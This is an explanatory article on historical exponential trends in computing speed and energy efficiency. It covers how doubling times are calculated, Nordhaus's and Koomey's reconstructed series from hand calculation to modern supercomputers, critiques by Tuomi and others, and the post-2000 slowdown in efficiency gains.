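# Exponential trends in computing speed and energy efficiency, and whether they can be extrapolated to a limit

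## What the two trends measure and how exponential growth is calculated

Since the 1940s, electronic computers have come to perform more operations per second and use less electricity for each operation. When engineers and economists plot either measure against time on a logarithmic scale, the points for some eighty years of machines fall roughly along a straight line. Physics seems to limit how little energy an operation can use and how fast a machine can run, so one can extend the lines to estimate when they would reach those limits, and ask how reliable such an estimate is.

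An operation is one elementary step of calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication. In scientific computing and AI, the usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one arithmetic operation on numbers stored as a fraction and an exponent. Speed is the number of operations per second (FLOP/s), usually written with a prefix: giga- for 10⁹, tera- for 10¹², peta- for 10¹⁵ and exa- for 10¹⁸.

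Energy efficiency is the number of operations a computer performs per joule of electricity. A watt is one joule per second, so operations per joule is the same as operations per second per watt. A machine that achieves 60 gigaflop/s per watt performs 60 billion operations per joule and uses about 17 trillionths of a joule for each one.

Historical studies often use the kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) instead. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing*, Koomey, Berard and colleagues divided the number of computations each machine could do in an hour at full load by the kilowatt-hours it used in that hour. The result doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009, a trend now called Koomey's law. Full load is a convenient condition but not a typical one, since business servers come close to it only 5 to 15% of the time, according to the same paper.

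Moore's law describes the number of components on a chip, not computing speed or energy efficiency. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed the period to two years. People often restate this as "computing performance doubles every 18 months". That fits the record of personal computers well, but Koomey and colleagues point out that Moore never said it. Speed and efficiency depend on how fast the components switch, how many of them do useful work at once and how much energy each switch takes, and a component count measures none of these. For decades smaller transistors were also faster and used less power, so the trends are easy to confuse.

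### Speed is efficiency times power

One identity ties the two measures together:

operations per second = operations per joule × joules per second

Speed equals efficiency times power. This is true by definition, because the joules cancel, and it is useful for bookkeeping. El Capitan, a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, draws 29,685 kilowatts and performs 60.94 billion operations per joule, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026), a summary of the twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Multiplying these figures gives 1.809 exaflop/s, which is El Capitan's score on Linpack. The ranking is based on this benchmark, in which a machine solves a large system of linear equations using 64-bit numbers.

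LineShine, in Shenzhen, is 22% faster than El Capitan, at 2.198 exaflop/s, but it draws 42% more power, at 42,220 kilowatts. It therefore performs 52 billion operations per joule, which makes it about 15% less efficient. The most efficient machine on the list, KAIROS in Toulouse, performs 73 billion operations per joule but ranks 446th in speed because it is small.

The calculation is valid only if all the quantities refer to the same equipment under the same load. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) counts the electricity used for cooling and power conversion as well as by the chips. A chip's data sheet leaves out cooling and power conversion, so it gives a higher efficiency for the same hardware.

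### Exponential growth and doubling times

A quantity grows exponentially when it gains the same percentage in every equal stretch of time. In symbols,

x(t) = x₀e^(gt)

where x₀ is the starting value, t the time in years and g the continuous growth rate. Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives ln x(t) = ln x₀ + gt, the equation of a straight line with slope g. On a logarithmic scale equal distances stand for equal ratios, so the step from 1 to 10 takes up as much paper as the step from one million to ten million, and steady percentage growth looks straight. A bend in the line is a change in the growth rate. Such a scale also hides a good deal of scatter. In some recent years of the Koomey data the most and least efficient machines differ by a factor of two or three, which is barely visible on a chart that spans twelve powers of ten.

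The doubling time T is ln 2/g, or 0.693/g. With T in years, growth per year is 2^(1/T) − 1. A doubling time of 1.57 years gives 2^(1/1.57) − 1 = 0.555, or about 55% a year, and a doubling time of 2.6 years gives about 30%. Over a decade, the first rate multiplies a quantity by 83 and the second by 14.

A yearly growth rate r converts to a doubling time of T = ln 2/ln(1 + r) years. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing for AI, finds that the speed of AI chips at 16-bit precision has risen by 36% a year, which means a doubling every 2.3 years. The 40% yearly growth in energy efficiency reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) means a doubling about every two years.

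| Series | Doubling time | Growth per year | g | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computations per kilowatt-hour, 1946–2009 (Koomey and colleagues) | 1.57 years | 55% | 0.44 | 5.2 years |
| Efficiency of leading AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2.1 years | 40% | 0.34 | 6.8 years |
| 16-bit speed of AI chips (Epoch AI) | 2.3 years | 36% | 0.31 | 7.5 years |
| Invented slower series | 2.6 years | 30% | 0.27 | 8.6 years |
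| 16-bit speed of leading AI supercomputers (Pilz and colleagues) | 9 months | 150% | 0.92 | 2.5 years |

Some authors quote the logarithmic rate g itself as a percentage, which is easy to mistake for the ordinary annual growth rate. The economist Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, does so throughout, and warns that a quantity growing by 100% a year in the ordinary sense has a logarithmic rate of 69.3%. He reports that computing power grew at a logarithmic rate of 53.7% a year between the typical machine of the 1980s and that of the 1990s, which is 71% a year in ordinary terms.

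### When the two trends run parallel

Taking logarithms of the identity turns the product into a sum, so the growth rate of speed equals the growth rate of efficiency plus that of power. Speed and efficiency therefore grow at the same rate exactly when power per machine stays constant.

Personal computers came very close to this. Between 1975 and 2009, their speed doubled every 1.50 years and their efficiency every 1.52 years, according to Koomey and colleagues. These rates imply that power grew 0.6% a year, or about a quarter over the whole period, while speed rose more than six-million-fold. The increase in power may not be real, because the two doubling times come from separate regressions on partly different machines.

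By contrast, the speed of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to 2025, while their efficiency grew only 1.34-fold a year, according to Pilz and colleagues. The rest of the growth in speed came from power, which rose about 2.0-fold a year. (Multiplying 1.34 by 2.0 gives about 2.7 rather than 2.5, but the paper also reports that power doubled every 13 months, which is a factor of 1.9 a year and consistent with the other figures.) On a logarithmic scale, efficiency accounts for about a third of the growth in speed, so extrapolating the speed trend mostly means assuming that the supply of electricity to these machines will keep growing at the same rate.

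The identity can also be used to check figures from separate series. Epoch AI reports that the record for computing capacity in a single AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Its *AI energy use* gives a doubling time of ten months for the record for power. Subtracting the growth rate of power from that of computing capacity gives an efficiency gain of about half a doubling, or 43%, a year. This is close to Epoch AI's own estimate of roughly 40% for the improvement in AI hardware. The agreement may be slightly lucky, because the site with the most computing capacity need not be the one with the most power.

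### The time to reach a ceiling

If a quantity grows at a constant rate g from x₀ towards a ceiling L, the wait is

t = ln(L/x₀)/g

or, equivalently, the number of doublings between x₀ and L times the doubling time. Take an invented processor that performs 10¹⁰ operations per joule, in a world where the ceiling is 10¹⁶ and efficiency doubles every two years. The gap is a factor of a million. That is just under 20 doublings, so the wait is 40 years.

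If the estimate of the ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than seven years, earlier or later, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings. The shift is the same whether the ceiling is a thousand or a trillion times away. An error in the growth rate matters more here because it applies to every one of the 20 doublings. If efficiency doubles every three years, the wait is 60 years, and if it doubles every four, the wait is 80. The error in the ceiling matters more only when the ceiling is close. With a factor of 20 left to go, a tenfold error in L is about 3.3 of the remaining 4.3 doublings.

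Physical limits are hard to state in the units of the trends. The Landauer limit, for instance, is the minimum heat released when a machine erases one bit, so applying it requires an assumption about how many erased bits make up one FLOP. A rough assumption is good enough, because growth is exponential and the error changes the projected date only slightly. Growth rates are a bigger problem because they change. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. A thousandfold increase takes just under four years at the first rate and seven and a half at the second.

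The formula also assumes that the growth rate stays constant until the limit is reached. If growth is instead logistic, which looks exponential at first and then flattens, the calculated date will be too early even if L and the initial g are exact.

### What counts as an operation

To compare machines across a century, Nordhaus links several measures of performance. For machines before the Second World War, he mostly uses the time an addition takes, because commercial machines did little else. He also uses a measure from the roboticist Hans Moravec, which averages addition and multiplication times, weighted seven to one. Another formula, by Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation, includes memory, word length and the time for input and output. For mainframes, the usual measure was millions of instructions per second, and the most careful versions weighted each instruction by how often computer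 centres ran it. The later benchmarks time whole programs, including one that plays chess and one that simulates fluid flow.

The weights given to addition and multiplication substantially affect the average time per operation. One unit of computing power in this scheme is roughly the speed of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. That person averages 16 seconds per operation when doing seven additions for every multiplication, and 44 seconds when doing equal numbers of each.

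A wrong unit doesn't affect a trend's growth rate, though, as long as it is wrong by the same factor throughout. On a logarithmic plot, it moves the whole line up or down without changing the slope. Nordhaus finds that modern benchmarks are essentially multiples of one another, which suggests that the choice among them has little effect on the slope. But if the unit drifts over the life of the series, the drift looks like growth.

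A change in precision, the number of bits that store each number, is the obvious way for this to happen now. Arithmetic on 64-bit numbers (FP64) takes much more work than arithmetic on 4-bit numbers (FP4), but manufacturers quote both in FLOP/s. NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, an AI chip, is rated at 33 teraflop/s for FP64 and 35 petaflop/s for FP4, about a thousand times as much. The FP4 rating rises to 50 petaflop/s for calculations in which the chip can skip many zeros. A series that began with FP64 ratings and ended with FP4 ones would contain ten doublings from the change of unit. Spread over twenty years, they would make a true doubling time of two years look like one year. Pilz and colleagues avoid this in their main series by holding precision at 16 bits, although AI training moved from 32 bits to 16 and partly to 8 over the period they cover.

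A computer's measured speed depends on the task as well as the precision. El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflop/s on Linpack. TOP500 lists it at 0.017 exaflop/s on HPCG, a benchmark that depends heavily on moving data in and out of memory, and at 16.7 exaflop/s on a mixed-precision version of Linpack. Rankings can also change between benchmarks, with LineShine first on Linpack but fourth on the mixed-precision version.

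### The best machine, the average machine and the total

Even with the unit settled, "computers" can mean the fastest machine of the year, a typical one, or all of them added together, and these can grow at different rates. Pilz and colleagues found that the chips inside leading AI supercomputers became 1.6 times as fast each year, against 1.38 times for AI chips in general at 16-bit precision, probably because the builders of the largest systems buy the newest chips. Growth also differed by owner, at 2.7-fold a year for the leading company machines and 1.9-fold for the leading public ones.

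In the six months to November 2026, the fastest machine in the TOP500 ranking did not change. The combined speed of the 500 rose by 4.4%, the score needed to enter the list by 7.3% and the score of the fiftieth machine by 12%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*. In the previous six months, the combined speed had risen by 25%, and LineShine's speed equalled more than half of the net increase. Most new AI hardware goes into commercial data centres that never appear in the ranking.

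A total can measure either the stock of machines in use or the yearly additions to it, and the two can grow at different rates. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, while the amount newly installed was 2.7 times that of 2024. Leaving aside retired chips, these figures imply that the stock had grown almost fourfold in 2024, so its growth rate was already falling.

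The total computing power of all machines in use can also grow faster than the speed of each new machine, because the number of machines grows too. By Koomey and colleagues' count, the number of personal computers in use doubled about every three years between 1980 and 2008, while the speed of each new one doubled every year and a half. If the average machine in use improved as fast as the new ones, the world's total PC computing power doubled about once a year.

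## Reconstructed histories of computing speed since the nineteenth century

A long history of computing speed has to be assembled from shorter ones, joined at machines that two tests have in common, because no one has run the same benchmark on a nineteenth-century clerk, a vacuum-tube computer and a modern PC. If machine B adds 100 times as fast as machine A, and machine C scores 50 times as high as B on a later test, then C counts as 5,000 times as fast as A, even though A and C never took the same test. An error in one link changes the estimated speed of every later machine relative to every earlier one.

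Nordhaus compiled the best-documented series of this kind. It covers 253 devices, from pencil and paper to the PCs of 2006, each with a price and some measure of performance. Koomey and colleagues later reused its performance figures in their history of energy efficiency.

### From hand calculation to modern benchmarks

The scale starts at one for a person calculating by hand and rises through mechanical calculators, electromechanical machines, relays (switches worked by electromagnets), vacuum tubes, transistors and microprocessors.

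The evidence for the bottom of the scale is thin. Burroughs, a maker of adding machines, reported in 1909 that a clerk needed nine minutes to add a column of figures by hand and a minute and a half with a machine. For the abacus, Nordhaus relies on a 1946 contest in Tokyo, in which an abacus champion took 75 seconds on average to add 50 numbers and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator took 120. That would make a champion with an abacus about four and a half times as fast as someone calculating by hand, but Japanese licensing examinations from the 1950s suggest that users with the lowest grade of licence were only about 10% faster. Nordhaus found performance data on 32 technologies from before 1940, and he considers the prices and speeds of only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three.

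Many early machines could not multiply, so he assumes that their operators multiplied by repeated addition. He then puts addition and multiplication times on a common scale with a formula of Moravec's:

computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + (word length)/2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8]

The measure divides the amount of information an operation handles, in bits, by the average time per operation. A machine that adds long numbers therefore scores higher than one that adds short numbers in the same time.

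Knight's formula covers many of the computers built between 1944 and 1972, and ratings in millions of instructions per second (MIPS) extend the series into the 1980s. By then, testers calculated MIPS by running Dhrystone, a short program written in 1984, rather than by counting instructions. They divided a machine's score by that of the VAX 11-780, a minicomputer rated by convention at exactly one MIPS. Later benchmarks such as SPEC, a suite of real programs, also score machines relative to a reference machine. The VAX therefore links the earlier and later measurements. Nordhaus estimates its power at about 150 million times that of hand calculation, so a PC a thousand times as powerful as a VAX would have about 150 billion times the power of hand calculation.

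### Growth before and after the 1940s

Computing has improved by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion since people did it by hand, depending on the measure. From 1850 to 2006, speed increased by a factor of 2.05 trillion, speed per dollar after inflation by 7.1 trillion, and the computing power that an hour's wages will buy by 73 trillion. The last figure is the largest because wages rose faster than prices.

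Almost all of the improvement came after 1940. The doubling times below follow from the logarithmic growth rates that Nordhaus gives for the median machine of each period.

| Median machines compared | Speed | Speed per dollar | Speed per hour of labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand calculation to late 19th century | 11 years | 18 years | 13 years |
| Late 19th century to 1900–39 | 29 years | 63 years | 53 years |
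| 1900–39 to 1940s | 3.6 years | 13 years | 7.2 years |
| 1940s to 1950s | 1.5 years | 1.8 years | 1.6 years |
| 1950s to 1960s | 1.6 years | 1.6 years | 1.6 years |
| 1960s to 1970s | 2.8 years | 2.2 years | 2.1 years |
| 1970s to 1980s | 8.8 years | 2.4 years | 2.4 years |
| 1980s to 1990s | 1.3 years | 0.9 years | 0.9 years |
| 1990s to 2000–06 | 1.9 years | 1.1 years | 1.1 years |

The median machine was 18 times as fast as a person in 1900–39, about 1,700 times as fast in the 1940s, and about 840 billion times as fast in 2000–06.

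Nordhaus dated the break to 1944 with a Chow test, which checks whether two separate lines fit the data better than one and finds the best place to split them, though neighbouring years cannot be ruled out. He also fitted the logarithm of price with a line whose slope could change every ten years. Before 1945 the price of computing power fell by 0.6% a year with a standard error of 1.0, which is consistent with no progress. From 1945 to 1955 it halved every 1.5 years. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the work, used 187 devices and put the break at 1940. The difference hardly matters, because both dates fall in the years when engineers replaced mechanical calculators with machines built from relays and vacuum tubes and worked out how to store programs.

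Growth after the break was fast but uneven. On the fitted line, the price halved every 1.5 years in 1945–55, every 3.2 years in 1975–85, and every 0.9 years in the following decade. Nordhaus could not explain the slowdown of the 1960s and 1970s.

Computing speed grew slowly between the 1970s and the 1980s, with a doubling time of 8.8 years, probably in large part because the mix of machines changed. The median machine's memory halved between those decades, as one would expect if small personal computers were displacing larger machines in the sample. Personal computers themselves kept doubling in speed about every year and a half.

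### Speed and price are different series

Many popular charts of "computing power" plot speed per dollar. Over the whole period since hand calculation, speed per dollar has grown only three or four times as much as speed, but the two measures can differ far more over shorter periods. The median machine of the 1940s was 94 times as fast as that of 1900–39, yet the cost of a unit of computing power had fallen only 3.6-fold, because the first electronic computers were so expensive. Between the 1980s and 2000–06, speed rose about 5,600-fold while cost fell about 345,000-fold, so treating the price series as a speed series would overstate the gain by a factor of about 60.

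Cost and speed also improve for different reasons. Mass production and competition can make a computation cheaper without making any machine faster. A physical limit on how fast a machine can run is not direct evidence of when its price will stop falling.

Cost figures also require assumptions that speed figures do not. To turn a purchase price into a cost per computation, Nordhaus assumes a real interest rate of 10%, depreciation of 10% a year and 2,000 hours of use a year. Errors of 10 or 20% in these assumptions have little effect on a trend this steep. Deciding what to include in the price of computing is harder. In late 2005 a Pentium 4 processor cost $218 and the Dell PC that contained it cost $809. Much of the difference paid for disk drives, ports, software and assembly. By his estimate, excluding such extras would change the average price decline over four decades from 45% to 48%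 a year.

### How much the links matter

In 2002 Nordhaus estimated that computers had become 75 billion times as fast as hand calculation. In 2007 he put the figure at about 2 trillion, 27 times as much. Some of the increase reflects real progress between 2002 and 2006, but most of it comes from a change to the VAX, the machine used as a link in the series. He rated it at 12.5 million times hand speed in the earlier version and 150 million in the later one. If this revision raises the speeds of all electronic machines 12-fold, their growth rate since the 1940s stays the same, but the jump at the break looks larger and the average growth rate since 1850 rises by about 1.6 percentage points a year.

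The economist Ray Fair checked the linked index directly by timing a 1.7 GHz Dell PC, which took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. From these times, Moravec's formula rates the PC at 470 billion times the power of a person, against 410 billion in the index, so linking the tests seems to have introduced little error. But based on the times alone, the PC is only about 46 billion times as fast as a person. The formula also counts memory and word length, so the index measures something broader than speed.

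Knight's formula could have overstated the growth in computing speed. The version in Nordhaus (2007) multiplies word length by memory, so doubling a machine's memory doubles its score even if its speed stays the same, and memory grew very fast in the 1950s and 1960s. The effect on the trend was apparently small, because the index rose at nearly the same rate as the speed of addition from 1900 to 1978.

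Modern benchmarks also give different growth rates, even for identical machines. Over eleven months in 1998 and 1999, the scores per dollar of 30 PCs improved at a yearly rate of 38% on one suite of office programs and 24% on another. A longer comparison, from 1992 to 2002, gives a logarithmic growth rate of 62% a year for the index per dollar and 52% for a benchmark from the magazine *PC World*. Over ten years, these rates produce improvements of 490-fold and 180-fold. This discrepancy is a serious problem for dating a slowdown, but it does not cast doubt on the growth itself.

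Nordhaus argues that the changing mix of tasks makes the index, if anything, an underestimate, since today's programs would not have run at all on early machines. This is a good point about how useful computers have become, but it has little bearing on how many operations they perform per second.

### Moravec's and Kurzweil's series

Most other long series derive from Moravec's table of machines. It lists each machine's addition and multiplication times, memory, word length, price and equivalent in MIPS, so it can be used to track either speed or speed per dollar. Nordhaus used it as his model, but he found it poorly documented and sometimes wrong, so he went back to the original sources.

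AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) compares several series of speed per dollar. In Muehlhauser and Rieber's series, which extends data largely from Moravec, MIPS per dollar rose tenfold about every 20 years before the 1940s and about every five years after 1940, the latter equivalent to doubling every year and a half. Sandberg and Bostrom used a different compilation, by John McCallum, and found a tenfold rise every 5.6 years in MIPS per dollar but every 7.7 years in floating-point operations per second per dollar. If both rates held for 60 years, the total increase would differ about 800-fold depending on the unit.

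The series generally agree on growth since 1940, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because they share so much data. McCallum's compilation also supplied many of the later machines in Nordhaus. The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil drew on Moravec too, listing both the book *Mind Children* and Moravec's online table of processors as sources for his chart, *Exponential Growth of Computing, Twentieth Through Twenty-first Century*.

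Kurzweil's chart shows the calculations per second that $1,000 will buy. According to *transcending moores law* (2009), a blog post with an updated version of the chart, this quantity doubled every two years through five technologies, and more recently it doubled every year for 30 years. Kurzweil calls the pattern "double" exponential growth, meaning that the growth rate itself grows exponentially. In symbols, g(t) = g₀e^(kt), which gives

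x(t) = x₀ exp[(g₀/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

When the doubling time of computing speed shrinks, the curve bends upwards on a logarithmic scale. If the doubling time started at two years and halved every 30 years, it would be one year after 30 years, six months after 60 and three months after 90.

The decade-by-decade rates in Nordhaus don't follow such a curve. After 1945, growth in speed per dollar slowed for four decades, jumped, and then slowed a little. A smooth curve through the whole twentieth century bends upwards, but largely because speed per dollar grew so little in the decades before the war. The acceleration also didn't continue. AI Impacts found that in the years up to 2017, speed per dollar rose tenfold only every 10 to 16 years, which means it doubled every three to five years.

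The case for acceleration therefore depends heavily on the pre-war machines, for which the data are worst. Kurzweil's chart is meant to show the best value available at each date, and it includes Hollerith's tabulator, which processed the 1890 US census. The tabulator read a card about every two seconds, but it could only count, not subtract, multiply or divide, so any figure for its "calculations per second" depends partly on how one treats a special-purpose device. Nordhaus also notes that performance per dollar varied widely between devices a century ago and varies little now, so the chart-maker has the most freedom in the early period, when there were fewest machines to choose from. A tenfold change in the starting point in 1900 changes the growth rate up to 1940 by almost six percentage points a year, which is more than most estimates of the growth itself.

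Catalogues and museums are more likely to preserve successful designs than poor ones, so the surviving early machines were probably better than average. If so, the series overstates pre-war performance and understates the jump that followed, and survivorship bias could not have created the break.

### Tuomi's criticism

The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi thinks that smooth exponential curves depend largely on the choices of the people who draw them. In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, he mainly attacks the popular claim that chips, computers, or the computing power available at a fixed price improve twofold every 18 months.

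One of his objections is that the person drawing the chart can easily make the points line up by choosing between possible dates for each product. Manufacturers first sold 16-kilobit memory chips in 1976, for example, but one could also date the chip to 1983, based on the volume shipped. The objection is fair for short series, but the choice of dates matters less over 60 years. Moving every machine by seven years would not change the slope. Dating the earliest machines by introduction and the latest by peak sales would stretch 60 years to 67 and lower the growth rate by about a tenth.

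Tuomi also looked at all the Intel processors with published MIPS ratings from 1971 to 1995, including the cheap and low-power versions that charts usually leave out. The ratings doubled only about every three years, and after 1982 they stopped rising for three and a half years. This is good evidence against the claim of a regular 18-month doubling. It is weaker evidence about the growth of computing power because, as Tuomi stresses, MIPS don't measure how much data each instruction handles, which rose from 4 bits at a time in Intel's first microprocessor to 32 in the Pentium.

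He goes further and argues that computing power has no definition independent of the task, so there is no basis for saying that it has grown exponentially. He is right about the definition, and benchmark designers have repeatedly changed their tests, sometimes because manufacturers had written compilers (the programs that translate code for the machine) to do well on them. But his conclusion doesn't follow. Disagreement between benchmarks makes the growth rate uncertain, as the PC comparisons show, yet every candidate measure from addition time to SPEC shows speed rising by many orders of magnitude after the 1940s. One cannot justify quoting a doubling time to the month without saying what the machines were doing.

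Tuomi cites studies from before the early 1990s in which the price of a computer of constant quality fell by 20 to 30% a year. He converts this to a halving every 45 or 32 months, but those are the doubling times of a price that *rises* by 20 or 30% a year. A price that falls at those rates halves every 37 or 23 months. Both are slower than a halving every 18 months, though 23 months is not much slower. In a later study he quotes, desktop prices fell by 41% a year from 1994 to 1999, halving every 16 months. In another, PC prices fell by only 17% a year over nearly the same period.

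These estimates disagree partly because they price different things. Most of the studies estimate the value of a whole computer from features such as memory and disk size, whereas Nordhaus prices a computation. He finds that the price of computing power halved about every 16 months from 1969 to 2005. The US government's index for computers and peripherals implies that prices halved every 44 months over almost the same years. He points out that the government indexes of the time contained no measure of performance. His series is more relevant to the history of computing speed, while the official index is closer to what a buyer experiences.

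KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate the matter at a conference that year. Kurzweil answers this kind of criticism by saying that his case does not rest on Moore's law, because the observations come from many technologies and the shrinking of transistors is only one of them. Tuomi's evidence on chips does little to challenge this point, and the longer record supports it. The median machine became about 70 times as fast between the 1940s and the 1950s, when computers used vacuum tubes and individual transistors rather than integrated circuits. Even in the age of the microprocessor, chip density accounts for only part of the growth. Nordhaus finds that from 1982 to 2001 computing power grew 18% a year faster than a doubling of components every 18 months would imply.

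## Reconstructed histories of energy per computation since 1946

Dividing an old computer's speed by its power consumption gives its energy efficiency. Koomey and colleagues took most of their speed figures from Nordhaus and collected the full-load power figures themselves.

ENIAC, the vacuum-tube computer announced in February 1946, did about 18 computations a second on Nordhaus's scale, or 65,500 an hour. It drew 150 kilowatts, so it did 437 computations per kilowatt-hour. An Apple MacBook from 2008 did 13.3 billion a second on 28 watts, or 1.7 × 10¹⁵ per kilowatt-hour, about four trillion times as many as ENIAC.

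The energy per computation fell from 8,200 joules to two billionths of a joule. A computation here is one unit of Nordhaus's index and represents much more work than a single addition. In *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*, Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) put the energy of one operation in the 1940s at about 100 joules, about one-eightieth of the 8,200 joules above.

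### Measuring the power of old machines

*Assessing Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computation over Time* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2009), an earlier version of the study, contains the full data and lists the speed and power of 76 machines. The team accepted only measured power, because the rating printed on a computer's power supply is usually two to three times what the computer typically draws. They relied mainly on surveys that Martin Weik compiled for the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratories for machines from the 1940s to the early 1960s. Weik gives 174 kilowatts for ENIAC, while the *New York Times* reported 150 in 1946, apparently because engineers had modified the machine in between. Koomey measured surviving examples of several 1980s home computers in Microsoft's computer archives.

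Figures for power at full load were hard to find because almost all published studies of personal computers report idle power. For some machines, the team substituted the highest power during start-up, and for a handful from around 2001 they added 20 watts to the idle figure. They brought several newer computers to full load by opening 15 browser windows in quick succession. One gaming PC never got beyond 60% load, so they extrapolated its power at full load.

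These methods are rough, but their errors hardly affect a trend this steep. Efficiency doubled about 40 times between 1946 and 2009. If the team had overestimated the power of all the latest machines by a factor of two, there would have been 41 doublings, and the doubling time would be 1.54 years instead of 1.57.

### Growth by era

The team fitted a straight line to the logarithm of computations per kilowatt-hour, first for all the machines and then for separate periods. The table gives the results from the 2009 data, with 95% confidence intervals converted from growth rates into doubling times.

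| Machines | Number | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, 1946–2009 | 76 | 1.57 years | 1.5–1.6 years |
| Vacuum-tube era, 1946–58 | 10 | 1.35 years | 0.9–2.4 years |
| Change to transistors, 1958–63 | 19 | 1.18 years | 0.6–460 years |
| 1963–81 | 5 | 1.55 years | 1.1–2.5 years |
| All, 1981–2009 | 45 | 1.53 years | 1.4–1.6 years |
| Personal computers, 1981–2009 | 31 | 1.49 years | 1.4–1.6 years |

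The growth rates are precise only for the long periods. MIT Technology Review's *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (2011) called the trend "Koomey's law". In it, Koomey stressed that efficiency was already doubling every 18 months before transistors, and described this as "a fundamental characteristic of information technology that uses electrons for switching". The data from the ten tube machines do show rapid improvement, since even the slow end of the interval is a doubling every 2.4 years, but they can't show whether efficiency improved faster or slower than it did later. Leaving out ENIAC alone would change the tube-era doubling time from 1.35 years to 1.2.

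The data for the following decades are even sparser. Koomey and colleagues conclude that progress slowed in the era of discrete transistors (individual transistors wired together, before integrated circuits), but the data include only three machines between 1963 and 1981: two minicomputers and the Cray-1 supercomputer.

Efficiency doubled every 1.28 years from 1946 to 1981 and every 1.53 years from 1981 to 2009, but every 1.57 years over the whole period. The overall doubling time is longer than either of the others because the two fitted lines don't meet. In 1981 the later line starts about 13 times lower than the earlier one ends, because the sample changes from mainframes, minicomputers and a supercomputer to small personal computers, some of which were quite inefficient. The Commodore 64 of 1982, for example, did fewer computations per kilowatt-hour than the Cray-1 of 1976. The overall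 doubling time therefore partly reflects which machines were in the sample.

### From tubes to transistors

The clearest jump in the series comes around 1959. The last four tube machines in the 2009 data, from 1955 to 1958, did between 31,000 and 305,000 computations per kilowatt-hour. The median for the 13 machines from 1959 to 1961 was 3.2 million. According to Koomey and colleagues, a logic gate made from discrete transistors used about a tenth of the power of one made from tubes.

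In those three years, the most efficient machines did about a hundred times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as the least efficient. All 13 machines used transistors, so the spread reflects how differently engineers built the first transistor computers, not the sale of older tube computers alongside them. The Burroughs D204 and the NCR 304, both from 1959, have the same speed on Nordhaus's scale, but the D204 drew 1.9 kilowatts and the NCR 304 drew 42.

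By the 2000s the spread in efficiency among computers from the same year had shrunk to a factor of two or three, and much of it came from mixing different kinds of computer. In 2009 a Dell laptop did three times as many computations per kilowatt-hour as a Dell server. At a doubling time of 1.57 years, a factor of three equals two and a half years of progress, so a short series that began with servers and ended with laptops would show a much larger improvement than either kind of machine had made.

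### Why speed and efficiency are not independent evidence

The trends in speed and energy efficiency have almost the same slope. For personal computers, the doubling times are 1.50 and 1.52 years. This similarity doesn't independently confirm either trend, because efficiency is speed divided by power and both series take their speed data mostly from Nordhaus. The two trends can diverge only if power changes.

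Among personal computers, power use changed far less than speed. The fastest PC in the 2009 data is 1.4 million times as fast as the slowest, while the highest power draw is only 20 times the lowest. The original IBM PC of 1981 used 72 watts at full load, and a Dell OptiPlex of 2009 used 74. The Dell was about 74,000 times as fast, so dividing performance by power makes it about 71,000 times as efficient.

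An error in the speed data would affect both trends equally. If Nordhaus's index overstated the growth of performance by five percentage points a year, both lines would be too steep by that amount and would still run parallel. The energy study adds only power measurements, which show that designers of personal computers used gains in efficiency to make machines faster at roughly constant power.

Lower power contributes more when the comparison goes back to 1946. The MacBook is 730 million times as fast as ENIAC and uses about 1/5,400 of the power. On a logarithmic scale, lower power accounts for 30% of the gain in efficiency. Much of that share comes from comparing a room-sized machine with a laptop.

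Some later accounts give 1.57 years as the doubling time of both speed and efficiency. That figure is for the efficiency of all kinds of computer since 1946, whereas the 1.50 years for speed covers only personal computers since 1975. Even for personal computers, the numbers depend on the sample. The 2009 version started with the IBM PC in 1981 and gave 1.45 years for speed and 1.49 for efficiency. The published paper started with the Altair, a kit computer from 1975, and both doubling times were slightly longer. These differences don't mean much, but they are as large as the gap between the speed and efficiency trends.

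### The slowdown after 2000

In 2009 the team wrote that they had every reason to expect the trends to continue for at least five to ten years, but the efficiency trend had already slowed. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not looked closely at the period after 2000 in the original work. When he went back to the same data, he found that efficiency at full load had doubled only every 2.6 years after 2000. Koomey (2015), in *Our article, "Efficiency's brief reprieve"*, gives 2.7 years. He attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling, the rule by which smaller transistors also used proportionately less power.

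The 2009 table shows how a long-run fit can hide such a change. The 30 machines from 2000 onwards give a doubling time of 2.6 years, with a 95% interval of 2.1 to 3.3. The 46 earlier machines give 1.57 years, and so do all 76 together, so adding a decade of slower growth did not change the overall figure. On average, the machines of 2001 were more efficient than the long-run line predicts by a factor of 1.8, and those of 2009 were less efficient by a factor of 2.5. Neither gap looks unusual, because a typical machine in the series is off the line by a factor of 3.4. The fit has an R² of 0.98, meaning that the line accounts for 98% of the variation in the logarithm of efficiency. This is not strong evidence of a constant rate, because any roughly straight series that spans twelve powers of ten will have a high R².

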